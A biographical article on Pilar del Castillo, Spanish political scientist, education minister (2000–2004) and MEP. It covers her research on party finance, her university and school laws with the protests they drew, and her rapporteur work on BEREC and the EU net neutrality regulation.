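# Pilar del Castillo: Spanish education minister and European digital legislator

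## Academic career, public offices and the work of a rapporteur

Pilar del Castillo Vera (born 31 July 1952 in Nador, then part of the Spanish protectorate in Morocco) is a Spanish political scientist and politician of the Partido Popular, Spain's main centre-right party. She headed the state polling institute from 1996 to 2000, served as Minister of Education, Culture and Sport under José María Aznar from 2000 to 2004, and has sat in the European Parliament since July 2004. Most of her influence on EU law comes from her work there as a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position on a proposal and leads its negotiators. She was rapporteur for the regulations that created the EU's body of telecoms regulators and introduced net neutrality, the Electronic Communications Code and the Data Act. These laws apply to telecoms operators, cloud companies and makers of connected products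 across the EU. The European Commission has since proposed to amend or replace several of them.

### Research on party money

Del Castillo took a law degree at the Complutense University of Madrid in 1974 and later a master's degree in political science at Ohio State University, on a Fulbright scholarship. Her biographies give different dates for the scholarship and the master's. Powerbase's *Pilar del Castillo Vera*, a wiki entry that lists the European Parliament's directory among its sources, dates the scholarship to 1981–1982 and the degree to 1982. *PilarDelCastilloVera*, a page kept by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, gives the same dates, while the European Energy Forum's *Pilar del Castillo Vera* gives 1980. She may have won the scholarship in 1980, but 1982 looks like the better date for the degree.

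She finished her doctorate at the Complutense in 1983 with a thesis on the funding of parties and candidates in Western democracies. The Centro de Investigaciones Sociológicas (CIS), Spain's state institute for opinion polling and social research, gave the thesis its prize in 1984 and published it as a book the next year.

*La financiación pública de los partidos en España*, an article taken from del Castillo Vera's thesis, begins with the failure of earlier controls on political money. Britain had capped campaign spending since the late nineteenth century and the United States had banned some kinds of donation since the early twentieth, but competing parties did not have equal chances in either country. Campaigns then became more expensive, and parties turned to interest groups for money. Public subsidy, which began in Puerto Rico in 1957 and spread through much of Western Europe, was meant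 to give parties a more equal start, reduce donors' influence and let parties perform the role that post-war constitutions had given them.

The main objection to state funding was that a party that depends on it is no longer free. Germany's Constitutional Court partly accepted that view in 1966, when it struck down permanent subsidies and allowed only the reimbursement of election costs. German parties then began drawing advances on their next election subsidy, which del Castillo regarded as permanent funding in disguise.

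Del Castillo criticised Spain's subsidy formula because a party with thinly spread support could receive nothing. Under a decree-law of March 1977, written for the first democratic election, a party received one million pesetas for each seat in either chamber. It also received 45 pesetas for each vote for the Congress, but only in constituencies where it had won a seat, and 15 pesetas for each vote for a winning Senate candidate. In 1979 the Basque Nationalist Party won seven seats with 1.54 per cent of the national vote and received a subsidy, while the Partido de los Trabajadores, with 1.08 per cent and no seats, received none. In 1982 the CDS, a small centrist party, won 2.8 per cent of the vote and two seats, one in Madrid and one in Ávila. She calculated that with 50,000 fewer votes in Madrid and 20,000 fewer in Ávila, it would still have had about 2.5 per cent of the national vote,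 but no seats and no subsidy.

Paying parties by seat as well as by vote gave large parties a further advantage, because the d'Hondt formula, which Spain uses to turn votes into seats, already favours them. The Parties Law of 1978 applied the same two criteria to annual subsidies. The Congress passed the law almost unanimously. In the Senate the article on funding passed by only 83 votes to 72, although an amendment to pay by votes alone had won just ten. Del Castillo tentatively suggested that this was because every party in the Congress was short of money, whereas many senators were independents, 41 of them royal appointees, with no organisation to maintain.

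Del Castillo, who would later serve in a cabinet of the right, still defended public funding, mainly because so few Spaniards joined parties. A purely private system would have worked against the left, because parties of the right could turn to wealthier sympathisers, while the Socialists, the Communists and the unions close to them could not. But she warned that subsidised parties might stop recruiting and come to depend on the state, and that past some point the money would hinder democracy more than it helped.

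Her proposed reform would have paid a flat sum per vote to any party that won a deputy or cleared a national threshold of between 0.5 and 1 per cent. It also included advances, so that parties would not need to borrow from banks, a spending ceiling set per registered voter, and a single statute to replace scattered rules. Annual subsidies would be based on votes alone, but only parties with seats would receive them. She reasoned that the state owes parties equal treatment during the electoral contest, but that afterwards only those with enough support to win a seat have a claim on running costs. This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the proposal, because a party outside parliament would still begin every campaign with less money.

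The book remained a reference work on Spanish party finance. Ten years later, the constitutional lawyer Blanco Valdés (1995) cited it when discussing direct public funding as the most far-reaching measure in the field, because it might change the nature of parties.

By the end of the 1980s, part of her warning had come true. Public money had become almost the only income of the large parties, and the annual subsidy had doubled in 1987. Del Castillo (1990) examined what voters thought of this in *La financiación de los partidos políticos ante la opinión pública*, using two CIS surveys from June 1988 and January 1989. Only 58 per cent knew that parties received state money. About 38 per cent wanted members and sympathisers to pay for everything, another 30 per cent wanted them to pay most of it with some help from the state, and 7 per cent wanted the state to pay the whole cost.

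More than two thirds of respondents thought supporters should be the parties' main source of money, yet only 24 per cent said they would give any themselves. Del Castillo took the figures as a sign that private funding had more room to grow than the parties' dependence on subsidy suggested. That may be too optimistic, since people who tell an interviewer they would donate may never do so. The surveys better support her explanation of why Spanish parties were so weakly rooted. Nearly half of respondents identified with no party, about 3 per cent belonged to one, and the dictatorship had destroyed the family loyalties that kept voters attached to parties elsewhere. She did not expect Spain ever to develop mass parties.

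### From the university to the CIS

Del Castillo taught at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, where she became associate professor of constitutional law in 1986 and professor of political science and administration in 1994. She had changed disciplines before the second appointment, since she signed the 1990 paper as a political scientist. She edited collections on political and electoral behaviour (1994), culture and politics (1997) and political finance in Latin America (1998).

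In the mid-1990s she edited *Nueva Revista de Política, Cultura y Arte*, a journal of liberal-conservative leanings. Most of her biographies date this to 1995–1996, but *Pilar del Castillo Vera*, a profile by the EPP Group, her political group in the European Parliament, gives 1994–1996.

Del Castillo became president of the CIS in May 1996, the month the Partido Popular came to power. She stayed until April 2000, according to the CIS's *Presidents's gallery*. The institute runs the surveys that parties, newspapers and academics in Spain rely on, including polls of voting intention, and the government of the day chooses its president. The consolidated statute in BOE (1997), Spain's official gazette, defines it as an autonomous body under the Ministry of the Presidency whose purpose is the scientific study of Spanish society. A law of December 1995 governs its organisation.

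People in Spain still debate whether such a body can be neutral. Palomares-Herrera (2026) examines whether the institute's legal design does enough to protect its independence, especially when it publishes polls around elections. The article draws largely on case law and scholarship from the past decade, so it bears more on the office than on del Castillo's conduct in it. On 25 November 1997, she appeared before a committee of the lower house to explain the institute's work and aims (Congreso de los Diputados, 1997). The governing party's group had requested the hearing, so it is weak evidence of what the opposition thought. Her move directly from the institute into Aznar's cabinet on 27 April 2000 could also raise concerns about how close the CIS was to the government. As a minister, she carried through a university law and a school law.

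The Partido Popular lost the general election of March 2004. Del Castillo won a seat for Granada in the Spanish Congress and gave it up in July for one in the European Parliament.

### How an EU law passes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly every EU law. It sends each proposal to two legislators, the directly elected Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, which applied to all the digital laws del Castillo steered, both must agree on the same text.

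In Parliament the proposal goes to the committee responsible for the subject, which for telecoms is the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). Each political group has a coordinator on the committee. The coordinators bid for files using points, and larger groups get more points. The group that wins a file names the rapporteur, and the other groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate on their behalf. The rapporteur writes a draft report, which is in effect a list of amendments to the Commission's text, and other members add their own amendments, often several hundred. The rapporteur and shadows then merge what they can into compromise amendments, and the committee votes.

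Other committees with a stake in the subject can deliver an opinion, and each opinion has a rapporteur too. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists del Castillo as rapporteur "for the ITRE committee" on the directive on the security of network and information systems. The internal market committee led on that law, and she wrote ITRE's opinion.

After the committee vote, the negotiators can begin trilogue, the closed talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, unless the plenary (the full Parliament) objects. Meanwhile, the governments agree their position in the Council. The rapporteur speaks for Parliament, with the shadow rapporteurs in the room, and the country holding the Council's six-month presidency speaks for the governments. They work from a table with columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's amendments, the Council's version and the compromise. Any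 deal is provisional until both the plenary and the Council approve it. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

Most laws now pass this way at first reading. If the talks fail, the proposal goes to a second reading, where Parliament needs a majority of all its members to amend or reject the Council's text. The last resort after that is a conciliation committee.

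A rapporteur therefore drafts the text but does not control the result. She needs the support of the shadow rapporteurs to win a majority, and she cannot make the Council act faster. In a plenary debate on the telecoms package on 2 September 2008, which La Quadrature du Net reproduces in translation, del Castillo could only ask the governments to give telecoms at least a similar priority to energy. A law she steered may therefore also contain much that she argued against. The fair way to judge her part is to compare the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the final text.

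The finished law is usually a regulation or a directive. A regulation, such as the Data Act, applies directly in every member state from the date it sets. A directive, such as the Electronic Communications Code, requires each state to achieve a result by a deadline but leaves national parliaments to write the rules, so these can be late or differ slightly between the 27 states. Parliament also adopts non-binding reports on its own initiative, such as del Castillo's reports on cloud computing and on a digital agenda for 2015.

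### Offices and roles in the EPP Group

| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Associate professor of constitutional law, UNED |
| 1994 | Professor of political science and administration, UNED |
| May 1996 – April 2000 | President of the CIS |
| April 2000 – April 2004 | Minister of Education, Culture and Sport |
| March – July 2004 | Member of the Spanish Congress for Granada |
| July 2004 – present | Member of the European Parliament; member of ITRE in every term |
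| 2009 – 2014 | Member of the EPP Group Bureau |
| 2019 – 2024 | Chair of the delegation for relations with the Andean Community |
| Current term (from 2024) | Member of ITRE and of the India delegation; substitute on the internal market and culture committees |

The EPP Group, to which the Partido Popular belongs, is the centre-right group in the European Parliament, and its Bureau is part of the group's leadership. Several biographies also describe del Castillo as the group's coordinator or spokesperson in ITRE, without giving dates. Powerbase lists her as "vice-coordinator" for the EPP-ED, a name the group dropped in mid-2009 when the British Conservatives left. La Quadrature du Net lists her as full coordinator, also under the old name, but alongside a seat on the India delegation that she took up in 2009. The biography on the European Energy Forum site mentions the same India seat but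 calls her spokesperson, which seems to be a looser word for the same job. She was most likely deputy during the 2004–2009 term and coordinator for at least part of the next one. By December 2025 the EPP Group listed her as an ordinary member of ITRE.

### The European Internet Forum

Outside the committee, her most visible role has been in the European Internet Forum, formerly the European Internet Foundation. Members of the European Parliament founded it in 2000 to discuss digital policy with industry. It is a private association run by its politician members, with no official standing in Parliament. Membership fees from companies and other organisations fund its debates and dinners.

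Del Castillo was on the European Internet Forum's board of governors by about 2009 and chaired it soon afterwards. She was still chair while rapporteur on the Electronic Communications Code, according to Knowledge4Innovation's *Pilar del Castillo Vera*. It is unclear when she stepped down. Of two otherwise identical profiles from the forum, one lists her as chair and the other as a member of the steering committee.

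Critics of such forums object that a fee buys regular, friendly contact with the people who write the rules, and that consumer groups and small firms can rarely get the same access. Defenders answer that members of Parliament have few staff and need the people who run networks and markets to explain how they work. They add that an organised debate with several parties present is easier to monitor than a series of private meetings.

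The critics have some basis for concern in del Castillo's case, since she chaired a forum that companies fund while negotiating a law on the communications industry. This does not show that the forum changed the law, and lobbyists would have sought out the rapporteur anyway. Digital-rights campaigners objected separately to her voting record. La Quadrature du Net scored her on four votes on copyright enforcement and telecoms between 2007 and 2010, giving her between 2.6 and 41.9 points out of 100. The scores measure how closely she matched the group's own positions, not whether the forum influenced her.

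## Education minister, 2000–2004: the university law and the school law

Del Castillo became minister in April 2000, a few weeks after the Partido Popular had won an absolute majority. According to García de las Heras's *La Ley Orgánica de Universidades*, a critical account of the reform, she wanted to pass four education laws in two years. Two laws caused most of the conflict of her term: the university law (Ley Orgánica de Universidades, LOU) of December 2001 and the school law (Ley Orgánica de Calidad de la Educación, LOCE) of December 2002. An organic law needs the votes of more than half of all members of the Congress. The government had those votes on its own, so it could pass both laws despite strong opposition.

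### How the LOU changed the 1983 law

Spanish universities had governed themselves since 1983 under the Ley de Reforma Universitaria, a law of the first Socialist government. Del Castillo presented her draft replacement to the education committee of the lower house on 29 May 2001 and made her fullest case for it there (Congreso de los Diputados, 2001). The cabinet approved a revised bill on 27 July, and Vivat Academia's *El Consejo de Ministros remite al Parlamento el proyecto de Ley* (2001) reproduces the government's summary. The bill differed from the draft mainly in who would sit on the universities' governing bodies.

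| | 1983 law | Draft, May 2001 | Bill, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of rector | Vote of the university senate | Direct vote of staff and students, weighted by group | Same as draft |
| Examiners for permanent professors | Five: two chosen by the university, three by lot | Seven chosen by lot, all with a recognised research record | Same as draft |
| Contract teaching staff | Up to 20% (30% in technical schools) | Up to 49% | Up to 49% |
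| Professors' share of the senate | At least 60% | At least 70% | 51% for civil-servant professors with doctorates; the rest for each university to divide |
| Outsiders on the governing council | None | One third | Three, without a vote |
| Quality assessment | Left to each university | National agency | National agency |

Del Castillo wanted the new hiring rules to end inbreeding, departments' habit of giving permanent posts to their own people. Under the LOU, a candidate first had to pass a national test, the *habilitación*. The examiners needed official recognition for at least one six-year period of research, or two if judging candidates for full professorships. Passing gave a candidate a permanent right to compete for vacancies, but not a job. Each university then held its own competition among those who had passed, which the government argued protected university autonomy.

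The bill also created new kinds of contract. A junior lecturer with a doctorate had to have spent two years without ties to the hiring university. A "contracted doctor" could work mainly in research. Del Castillo had in mind academics who had gone abroad and could not return because universities could offer them only a junior contract or a civil-service competition.

Her plan for the social councils, which represent the wider society and supervise a university's finances, met more resistance. She explained that under the 1983 law a council saw the budget only after the university had taken every decision, so rejecting it meant an institutional conflict. She proposed giving the councils' non-academic members a third of the seats on the governing council, where they could raise problems earlier. The rectors feared political interference, and the ministry gave way, as CCOO's *Críticas de los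 rectores y la oposición al proyecto de Ley* (2001) reports. CCOO (Comisiones Obreras), one of Spain's two largest union confederations, campaigned against the law. Under the July bill, the president and two members of the social council could attend governing council meetings and speak, but not vote. But the final law made three outside members of the social council full members of the governing council.

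The bill strengthened the social council. All the council's voting members would come from outside the university. They would approve the budget, the multi-year plan and the rector's choice of manager, and would decide on pay supplements for professors.

The new quality agency, later known as ANECA, was to measure the performance of public and private universities and publish the results. Del Castillo said this would inform society and encourage comparison and competition. The rectors also wanted universities to be assessed, but by independent bodies with some international members, according to Eurofound's *Controversy over new universities law* (2001).

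### Her case for the reform

In her May statement, del Castillo called quality the "central objective" and argued that the 1983 law had served a period of growth that was now over. Student numbers had risen by 836,000 in 18 years, to 1,581,000. Nineteen public and 14 private universities had opened, but a falling birth rate meant there would soon be fewer students. Universities would now have to compete for applicants from the whole country. She described her way of choosing professors as "more open, more competitive and more transparent".

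On the election of rectors, she argued that a direct vote would give the rector a mandate from the whole university and let every student take part. The students were more concerned about the senate, where the draft reduced their share of seats. She replied that the cut was slight, since many universities already gave professors more than the legal minimum, but the figures she read out only partly supported her. Students and administrative staff held 36 per cent of the seats at the Complutense, 35 at the Autónoma of Madrid, 34 at the Politécnica of Madrid and 33 at Cádiz, and the draft's 70 per cent rule would have cut all four to 30. She said that some universities would even gain, but a ceiling of 30 per cent did not guarantee an increase at Carlos III, where the share was 28. The July bill dropped the rule.

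Del Castillo also cited a survey of rectors, presidents of social councils and regional education ministers, in which 96 per cent of respondents thought that the 1983 law needed reform. The question was about reform in general rather than her bill. The rectors never disputed that the law needed changing, so their rejection of her bill is harder to dismiss as a defence of the status quo.

She also defended the process by comparing it with the Socialists' handling of their own university law. They had sent their bill to parliament in June 1983, used the urgent procedure, held extra sessions in July and August and published the law on 1 September. Her draft had gone first to the Council of Universities, where rectors and regional ministers sit, and parliament would have the whole autumn to debate it. The comparison is fair on timing, since the LOU took almost five months in parliament and its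 predecessor about three. But she told the committee that parliament was the place to weigh the interests of society, "and not the interests of those affected by the issue". The rectors had asked for more time and promised to present alternatives by the end of May, and they might reasonably have wondered how much these would count.

### Rectors, strikes and the vote of December 2001

The July bill gave each university six months from the law's entry into force to elect a new rector and a new senate, which would then write new statutes. Sitting rectors could stand again, even if they had reached their term limit. The ministry argued that the whole university should choose the people who would write its statutes. Some rectors saw the clause as punishment for opposing the bill, according to CCOO's *Los rectores no tendrán que dimitir* (2001). In October del Castillo said she had proposed changes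 to the clause, according to Times Higher Education's *Spanish bill attacked by coalition* (2001). The Partido Popular then tabled an amendment that kept the election of new senates but let the new statutes decide whether a rector stayed. Del Castillo called the amendment another sign of her department's "flexibility" and said it did not affect the core of the law.

Congress passed the bill on 31 October by 197 votes to 129 (Congreso de los Diputados, plenary record, 2001). According to García de las Heras, the Catalan nationalists of Convergència i Unió and the regional party Coalición Canaria supported the law, though the Catalans also complained that it had been prepared hastily. Members had tabled about 800 amendments, and the rectors' conference, CRUE, had asked the speaker for a procedure that matched the bill's importance. By then 5,000 university teachers had signed manifestos against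 the bill, according to CCOO's *Movilizaciones contra la Ley de Universidades* (2001). *Dissenters fight Spain's reform law*, from the Canadian university teachers' association (CAUT), later put the number at more than 8,000.

Eurofound reported that 80 to 90 per cent of lecturers, researchers and administrative staff joined the strike on 7 November. CCOO's *Movilizaciones históricas en la Universidad contra la LOU* (2001) gives 90 per cent. The union also counted more than 200,000 people at 50 demonstrations and rallies that day. When students marched a week later, estimates for Madrid ranged from 10,000 (the ministry) to more than 50,000 (CCOO) and 100,000 (the student organisers). CCOO noted that even newspapers close to the government used 50,000. The ministry's nationwide total rose from 114,000 to 139,000, so its counts were not very reliable either.

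CRUE asked the government on 26 November to withdraw the bill and start again. Its communiqué, CRUE (2001), called the order to dissolve the existing senates "totally unacceptable", arguing that they were legitimately elected and able to write statutes under a new law. The University of Valencia's governing board voted unanimously that week to ask for del Castillo's resignation, as the university's paper, Nou Dise (2001), reported.

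The largest protest followed on 1 December. The New York Times put the number of students and staff protesting nationwide at about 100,000. CCOO's *La LOU fue aprobada por el Parlamento* (2002) claimed more than 300,000 in Madrid, while The Christian Science Monitor's *What's new* reported "tens of thousands" there. CCOO had helped to call the march, so the lower estimates seem more reliable. According to CAUT, The New York Times described the protests as the largest since Spain's transition to democracy. Twenty-five rectors marched. In *Negociar para rebajar la tensión*, the union leader Lezcano (2002) complained that Aznar had dismissed the protests as a "muddle" of a lot of people.

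Parliament gave the law final approval on 20 December, amid banners, insults and calls for the minister to resign. Six days later the rectors repeated their objections in CRUE's *Comunicado de la Conferencia de Rectores de las Universidades Españolas* (2001). They wrote that the law significantly reduced university autonomy, a right under the 1978 constitution, and that the government had wasted a general consensus for reform. The law also came with no specific funding, although Spain ranked second to last in the EU on resources for universities.

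The objection about money was probably the strongest, because a new agency and national examinations could do little for universities that were short of funds. The case on autonomy was more mixed, since Parliament dissolved elected senates and prescribed the make-up of governing bodies in detail, but universities still chose their own professors from those who had passed the national test. Eurofound's complaint that the law ignored the emerging European higher education area was overstated, because the final text has a short section on the subject, though it left the new degree structure for later.

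After the vote, del Castillo announced a special rule to cancel competitions for teaching posts that universities had advertised in the previous months, before the new hiring system took effect. CCOO replied that the ministry had agreed in January 2000 to give more staff secure jobs, at a time when it counted 25,000 in precarious posts. The union also called her unfit to run university policy because she had said that the university "has never been an easy enemy". An opponent reported the remark without its context, so it is hard to tell how she meant it.

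The LOU came into force on 13 January 2002 and led to elections at many universities. *L'endemà de la LOU* (El Temps, 2002) warned that if the government was slow to organise the *habilitación*, some universities might be unable to advertise posts until 2004.

### The LOCE: tracks, a final examination and religion

The university law abolished the national university entrance examination, and in May 2001 opposition members asked how upper secondary school would end without it. Del Castillo told them to wait for her plans for secondary education, due in the autumn. The answer came in the LOCE, which changed much of the Socialist school law of 1990. That law had kept pupils in broadly the same classes until compulsory schooling ended at 16.

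Under the LOCE, pupils would choose between a technological track and one combining sciences and humanities in the third year of secondary school, at about 14. The second track split in two in the fourth year. Every track led to the same certificate, and pupils could switch tracks between the third and fourth years. Those over 15 who wanted none of the tracks could enter a basic vocational training programme.

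The law also introduced a general examination at the end of the *bachillerato*, the two years of upper secondary school before university. Pupils would have to pass this external examination to receive the diploma. Previously, they had only needed to pass their courses, and the entrance examination mattered only if they wanted to go to university.

Under the new rules, religion became part of a compulsory subject whose marks counted. Pupils had to take either a Catholic class, taught by teachers the Church selected, or a secular class on world religions (Taipei Times, 2003). Other faiths that had agreements with the state could offer their own classes. Teachers' unions, parents' associations and opposition parties objected that a secular state was strengthening the Church's place in its schools.

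Del Castillo presented the bill to Congress on 3 October 2002. According to the Congreso de los Diputados (2002) summary, she argued that education needed a balance of learning, effort and responsibility, and that a badly designed system harmed the least advantaged most. The law's preamble explicitly linked it to her university reform through the idea that more evaluation of pupils, teachers, schools and the system as a whole would improve quality.

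Opponents thought the tracks would hurt the pupils she wanted to help. They called separating children at 14 segregation, because those who were struggling by then came disproportionately from poorer families and would end up together in the less academic classes. Del Castillo's side could answer that common classes were already failing many of these pupils, and that a shared certificate kept every route open. But a pupil can have the right to change track and still lack the preparation to do it, which weakens this answer.

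The government had fewer allies this time. Convergència i Unió, which had backed the LOU, and the Socialists each proposed a complete alternative text. The Basque nationalists, the left-wing Izquierda Unida and several smaller parties asked for the bill's withdrawal. Congress rejected all these proposals. On 23 November tens of thousands of people protested in Madrid, according to CCOO (2002). They chanted "No al Castillazo" and "Pilar del Castigo", a pun on the minister's surname and the Spanish word for punishment.

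### After the change of government

When the Socialists won the election of March 2004, only a few provisions of the LOCE had taken effect, such as stricter rules on moving up a year. In May the new government postponed the rest, including the tracks and the final examination. In 2006 the Socialists replaced the LOCE with their own school law, which no longer required pupils to take either religion or a secular equivalent. The tracks were never introduced, so there are no results to show whether they would have segregated pupils.

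After the Partido Popular returned to power, it revived the ideas in its 2013 school law, which divided the fourth year of secondary school into academic and applied options and introduced external final examinations. The government suspended the examinations' effect on diplomas in 2016, and another Socialist-led government replaced the law in 2020.

The LOU lasted much longer. The Socialists amended it rather than repealing it, although García de las Heras argued that such a hasty law, passed without consensus, could survive only as long as its party stayed in power. Congress passed the amendments on 29 March 2007 with 183 votes, and only the Partido Popular opposed them, according to the Ministerio de Educación y Ciencia's *El Congreso aprueba la reforma de la LOU* (2007). The amendments replaced the *habilitación*, which the ministry considered slower and less efficient, with a review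 of each candidate's record. They let universities choose whether the senate or the whole university elected the rector. They also introduced the European structure of bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees and turned ANECA into a public agency with a larger role.

The Andalusian parliament also went to the Constitutional Court to challenge more than a dozen provisions of the LOU, including those on seats for social council members on the governing council and the election of new senates. The court did not rule until 2012 (BOE, 2012), ten years after the universities held those elections.

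Organic Law 2/2023 replaced the LOU. It also repealed nearly all of the 2007 amending law, effective 12 April 2023, according to the consolidated text of BOE's *Ley Orgánica 4/2007, de 12 de abril* (2007). ANECA continues to assess academics and universities nationally, and the 2023 law again requires public universities to elect their rectors by a direct, weighted vote, as del Castillo's law did.

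## Telecoms laws: regulators, net neutrality and the Electronic Communications Code

As a minister, del Castillo could pass contested laws with her own party's votes. In the European Parliament, she had to negotiate with other political groups and then with national governments, which cut back the Commission's plans in all three of her telecoms laws.

### A body of regulators instead of an EU authority

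Every EU country has a telecoms regulator. Among other things, it decides whether a dominant operator, usually the former state monopoly, must let rivals use its lines, and at what price. By 2007 the 27 regulators were applying the same EU rules quite differently. They met in a European Regulators Group, but in practice the group could act only if they all agreed.

In November 2007 the Commission proposed replacing the group with a European Electronic Communications Market Authority. According to the European Parliament's *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) and the Office* (2007), the authority would give opinions by simple majority, advise on radio spectrum, run a European telephone prefix and absorb ENISA, the EU's network security agency. Its budget would rise from €10 million in the first year to €28 million in the third.

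The planned authority's powers were mostly advisory. *Europe* (2008), a press report from the following July, overstates them by describing the authority as a centralised body that could overrule national regulators. The Commission wanted to make the final decision itself, and a companion proposal would have let it veto the obligations that a national regulator placed on a dominant operator.

Del Castillo's committee report of July 2008 replaced the authority with a Body of European Regulators in Telecom (BERT), which would consist of the 27 national regulators and decide by absolute majority. ENISA stayed separate, member states kept control of numbering, and BERT would advise on spectrum only when asked. The Commission and the national regulators would have to take "the utmost account" of BERT's opinions and publish how they had done so. In the plenary debate that September, del Castillo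 praised the commissioner, Viviane Reding, for defending competition and consumers, according to La Quadrature du Net's translation. She therefore seems to have objected more to the Commission's means than to its aims.

Funding was the weak point of del Castillo's plan. The European Parliament's summary of the July report puts the EU's share at one third and the national regulators' at two thirds, while the press report gives the shares the other way round. Socialist members objected that mixed funding would compromise the body's independence, and del Castillo agreed to reconsider the funding. The plenary passed a version of the plan on 24 September 2008, by 490 votes to 105 with 14 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's French summary of that vote, this version kept both sources of funding but let the regulators' own board set their contributions.

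The Commission accepted 75 of Parliament's 164 amendments in full and 32 in part. It adopted the idea of a body of regulators, but its revised proposal of November 2008 still included decisions on numbering and advice on network security. The Council preferred a "Group of European Regulators in Telecoms". In May 2009 Parliament approved a compromise that created BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications. According to the European Parliament's summary of the second reading, BEREC's board normally needs a two-thirds majority, which was then 18 of 27 votes, compared with 14 for an absolute majority. The Commission attends only as an observer. BEREC has advisory powers and no legal personality. It is supported by a separate office, an EU body funded by the EU budget and voluntary national contributions. The regulation took effect on 7 January 2010.

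BEREC closely resembles the body del Castillo proposed, but with a higher voting threshold. The governments did not want a strong authority either. A later evaluation, summarised by the legislative database Parltrack, found that a body made up of national regulators, as BEREC is, can struggle to align European objectives with national views. In 2016 the Commission tried again, proposing to turn BEREC into a full EU agency, but the Council of the EU's 2018 text gave agency status only to the support office.

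Two smaller pieces of work followed. Del Castillo's own-initiative report on a digital agenda for 2015, which Parliament adopted in May 2010, called for affordable broadband in every household by 2013. Two weeks later the Commission set the same deadline for broadband coverage, though her report may not have influenced it, since the idea was already in circulation. She wrote only ITRE's opinion on the first network security directive, which required operators of essential services such as energy and transport to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents.

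### The dispute over specialised services

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike, apart from defined exceptions. In 2012 BEREC found that restrictions on services such as Skype affected about one in five fixed-line users and more than one in three mobile users, according to EUobserver's *MEPs back net neutrality*. The following year the commissioner Neelie Kroes proposed a regulation that would ban most blocking and slowing of traffic but let operators sell "specialised services", which run with guaranteed quality alongside the ordinary internet.

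Reserving network capacity for a link between a rural clinic and a city hospital is easy to justify, since a video consultation may be useless if the picture freezes. But sites such as YouTube and Netflix already work over an ordinary connection. If an operator could sell them reserved capacity, a new video company with less money would have to reach the same viewers over a slower connection.

Members tabled more than 800 amendments to del Castillo's draft, almost a fifth of them on net neutrality, according to Iptegrity's *Net neutrality gets final scrutiny in EU Parliament*. The committee adopted her report on 18 March 2014 by 30 votes to 12, with 14 abstentions (Agence Europe, *EP Committee divided over net neutrality*, 2014). La Quadrature du Net complained in *Net Neutrality* (2014) that she had first tried to define net neutrality as equal treatment of "equivalent" traffic only, which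 would have let operators treat video differently from calls, and that she gave way in last-minute talks. The word "equivalent" appears in the European Parliament's summary of the report, *Open internet access* (2014), but not in the text that del Castillo quoted after the vote.

The wording of the exception changed at every stage:

| | Commission, 2013 | Del Castillo's committee, March 2014 | Plenary, April 2014 | Final regulation, 2015 |
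|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | No definition | Definition in the preamble | Definition in the articles | Duty to treat traffic equally, without the term |
| Specialised service | Operator controls quality from end to end | Operator aims at enhanced quality | Service requires enhanced quality | Optimisation is necessary for a specific level of quality |
| Harm to ordinary access | No recurring or continuous impairment | No "material" detriment | No detriment | No detriment to availability or general quality |

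The day after the committee vote, EDRi, an association of digital-rights groups, republished del Castillo's defence of her text with its own comments inserted (EDRi's *FAQ* (2014)). She argued that specialised services already existed, with 27.2 million customers for internet television alone, and that her report added safeguards to an unregulated market. She said nobody would have to buy these services, and operators could not degrade ordinary access to push people towards them.

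Her sharpest criticism was of a rival amendment that excluded any service "functionally identical" to one on the open internet. She asked whether cable companies would have to stop sending television through a decoder, and whether people would have to dial the emergency number through Skype because Skype and a 4G voice call do the same job.

EDRi replied that the Netherlands and Slovenia had net neutrality laws that did not define specialised services, and that the existing services caused no problem. It noted that del Castillo had promised that specialised services would not slow down other people's internet, while her text ruled out only "material detriment", which it did not define. The ban on discrimination also applied only within the data volumes and speeds in a customer's contract. And if a service worked as well over the ordinary internet, the operator would be charging for access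 to its own customers.

Del Castillo was right to object to the phrase "functionally identical", since a phone call may need a guarantee that a chat over Skype does not. But her objection did not explain why her own definition should cover services that did not need special treatment.

The plenary improved the definition of a specialised service. The liberals, who had backed del Castillo in committee, now tabled amendments matching those of the Socialists, the Greens and the left. *Amendment 237* and those that followed it, in the version by Trautmann, Andersdotter and colleagues (2014), required a specialised service to offer "functionality requiring enhanced quality from end to end". The clinic's link and the 4G call would meet this requirement, but ordinary video streaming would not. The amendments also barred operators from discriminating between functionally equivalent services.

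Parliament adopted the amended report on 3 April 2014 by 534 votes to 25, with 58 abstentions. The closest vote, 330 to 275, was on deleting a clause that preserved existing laws on unlawful content, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). Kroes and the British Conservative Vicky Ford had warned that the deletion would hinder action against serious crimes such as child pornography. The lobby group Cable Europe said the new text risked becoming "anti-innovation". Del Castillo, whose committee had just lost the main dispute, called the vote "an important step", according to Agence Europe's *Socialists and Greens satisfied with Del Castillo report* (2014).

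### The 2015 compromise

She then had to defend this text in trilogue against governments that would not accept the words "net neutrality". La Quadrature du Net's *EU Commission tries to rip citizens off Net Neutrality* (June 2015) accused her and Ford of betraying Parliament's vote "to please big telecom operators". The negotiators reached a deal on 30 June, and her committee recommended approving it without amendment.

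The plenary debated the deal on 27 October, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Europäischer Binnenmarkt der elektronischen Kommunikation* (2015). Del Castillo told members that all traffic would be treated equally and that nobody could pay for priority. Operators could intervene only against temporary or exceptional congestion, against cyberattacks or under a legal obligation. Julia Reda of the Greens answered that the deal let operators slow encrypted traffic and zero-rate favoured apps, which means not counting them against a customer's data limit. Sabine Verheyen, from del Castillo's own group, was also unhappy with the net neutrality rules, but she supported the package because operators had until then faced few restrictions.

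MEPs voted 436 to 238 to reject an amendment against managing traffic by class, according to IP-Watch's *European Parliament votes down net neutrality amendments* (2015). They also rejected amendments that would have let member states ban zero-rating. La Quadrature du Net's *Net Neutrality* (2015) gives the final result as 500 to 163.

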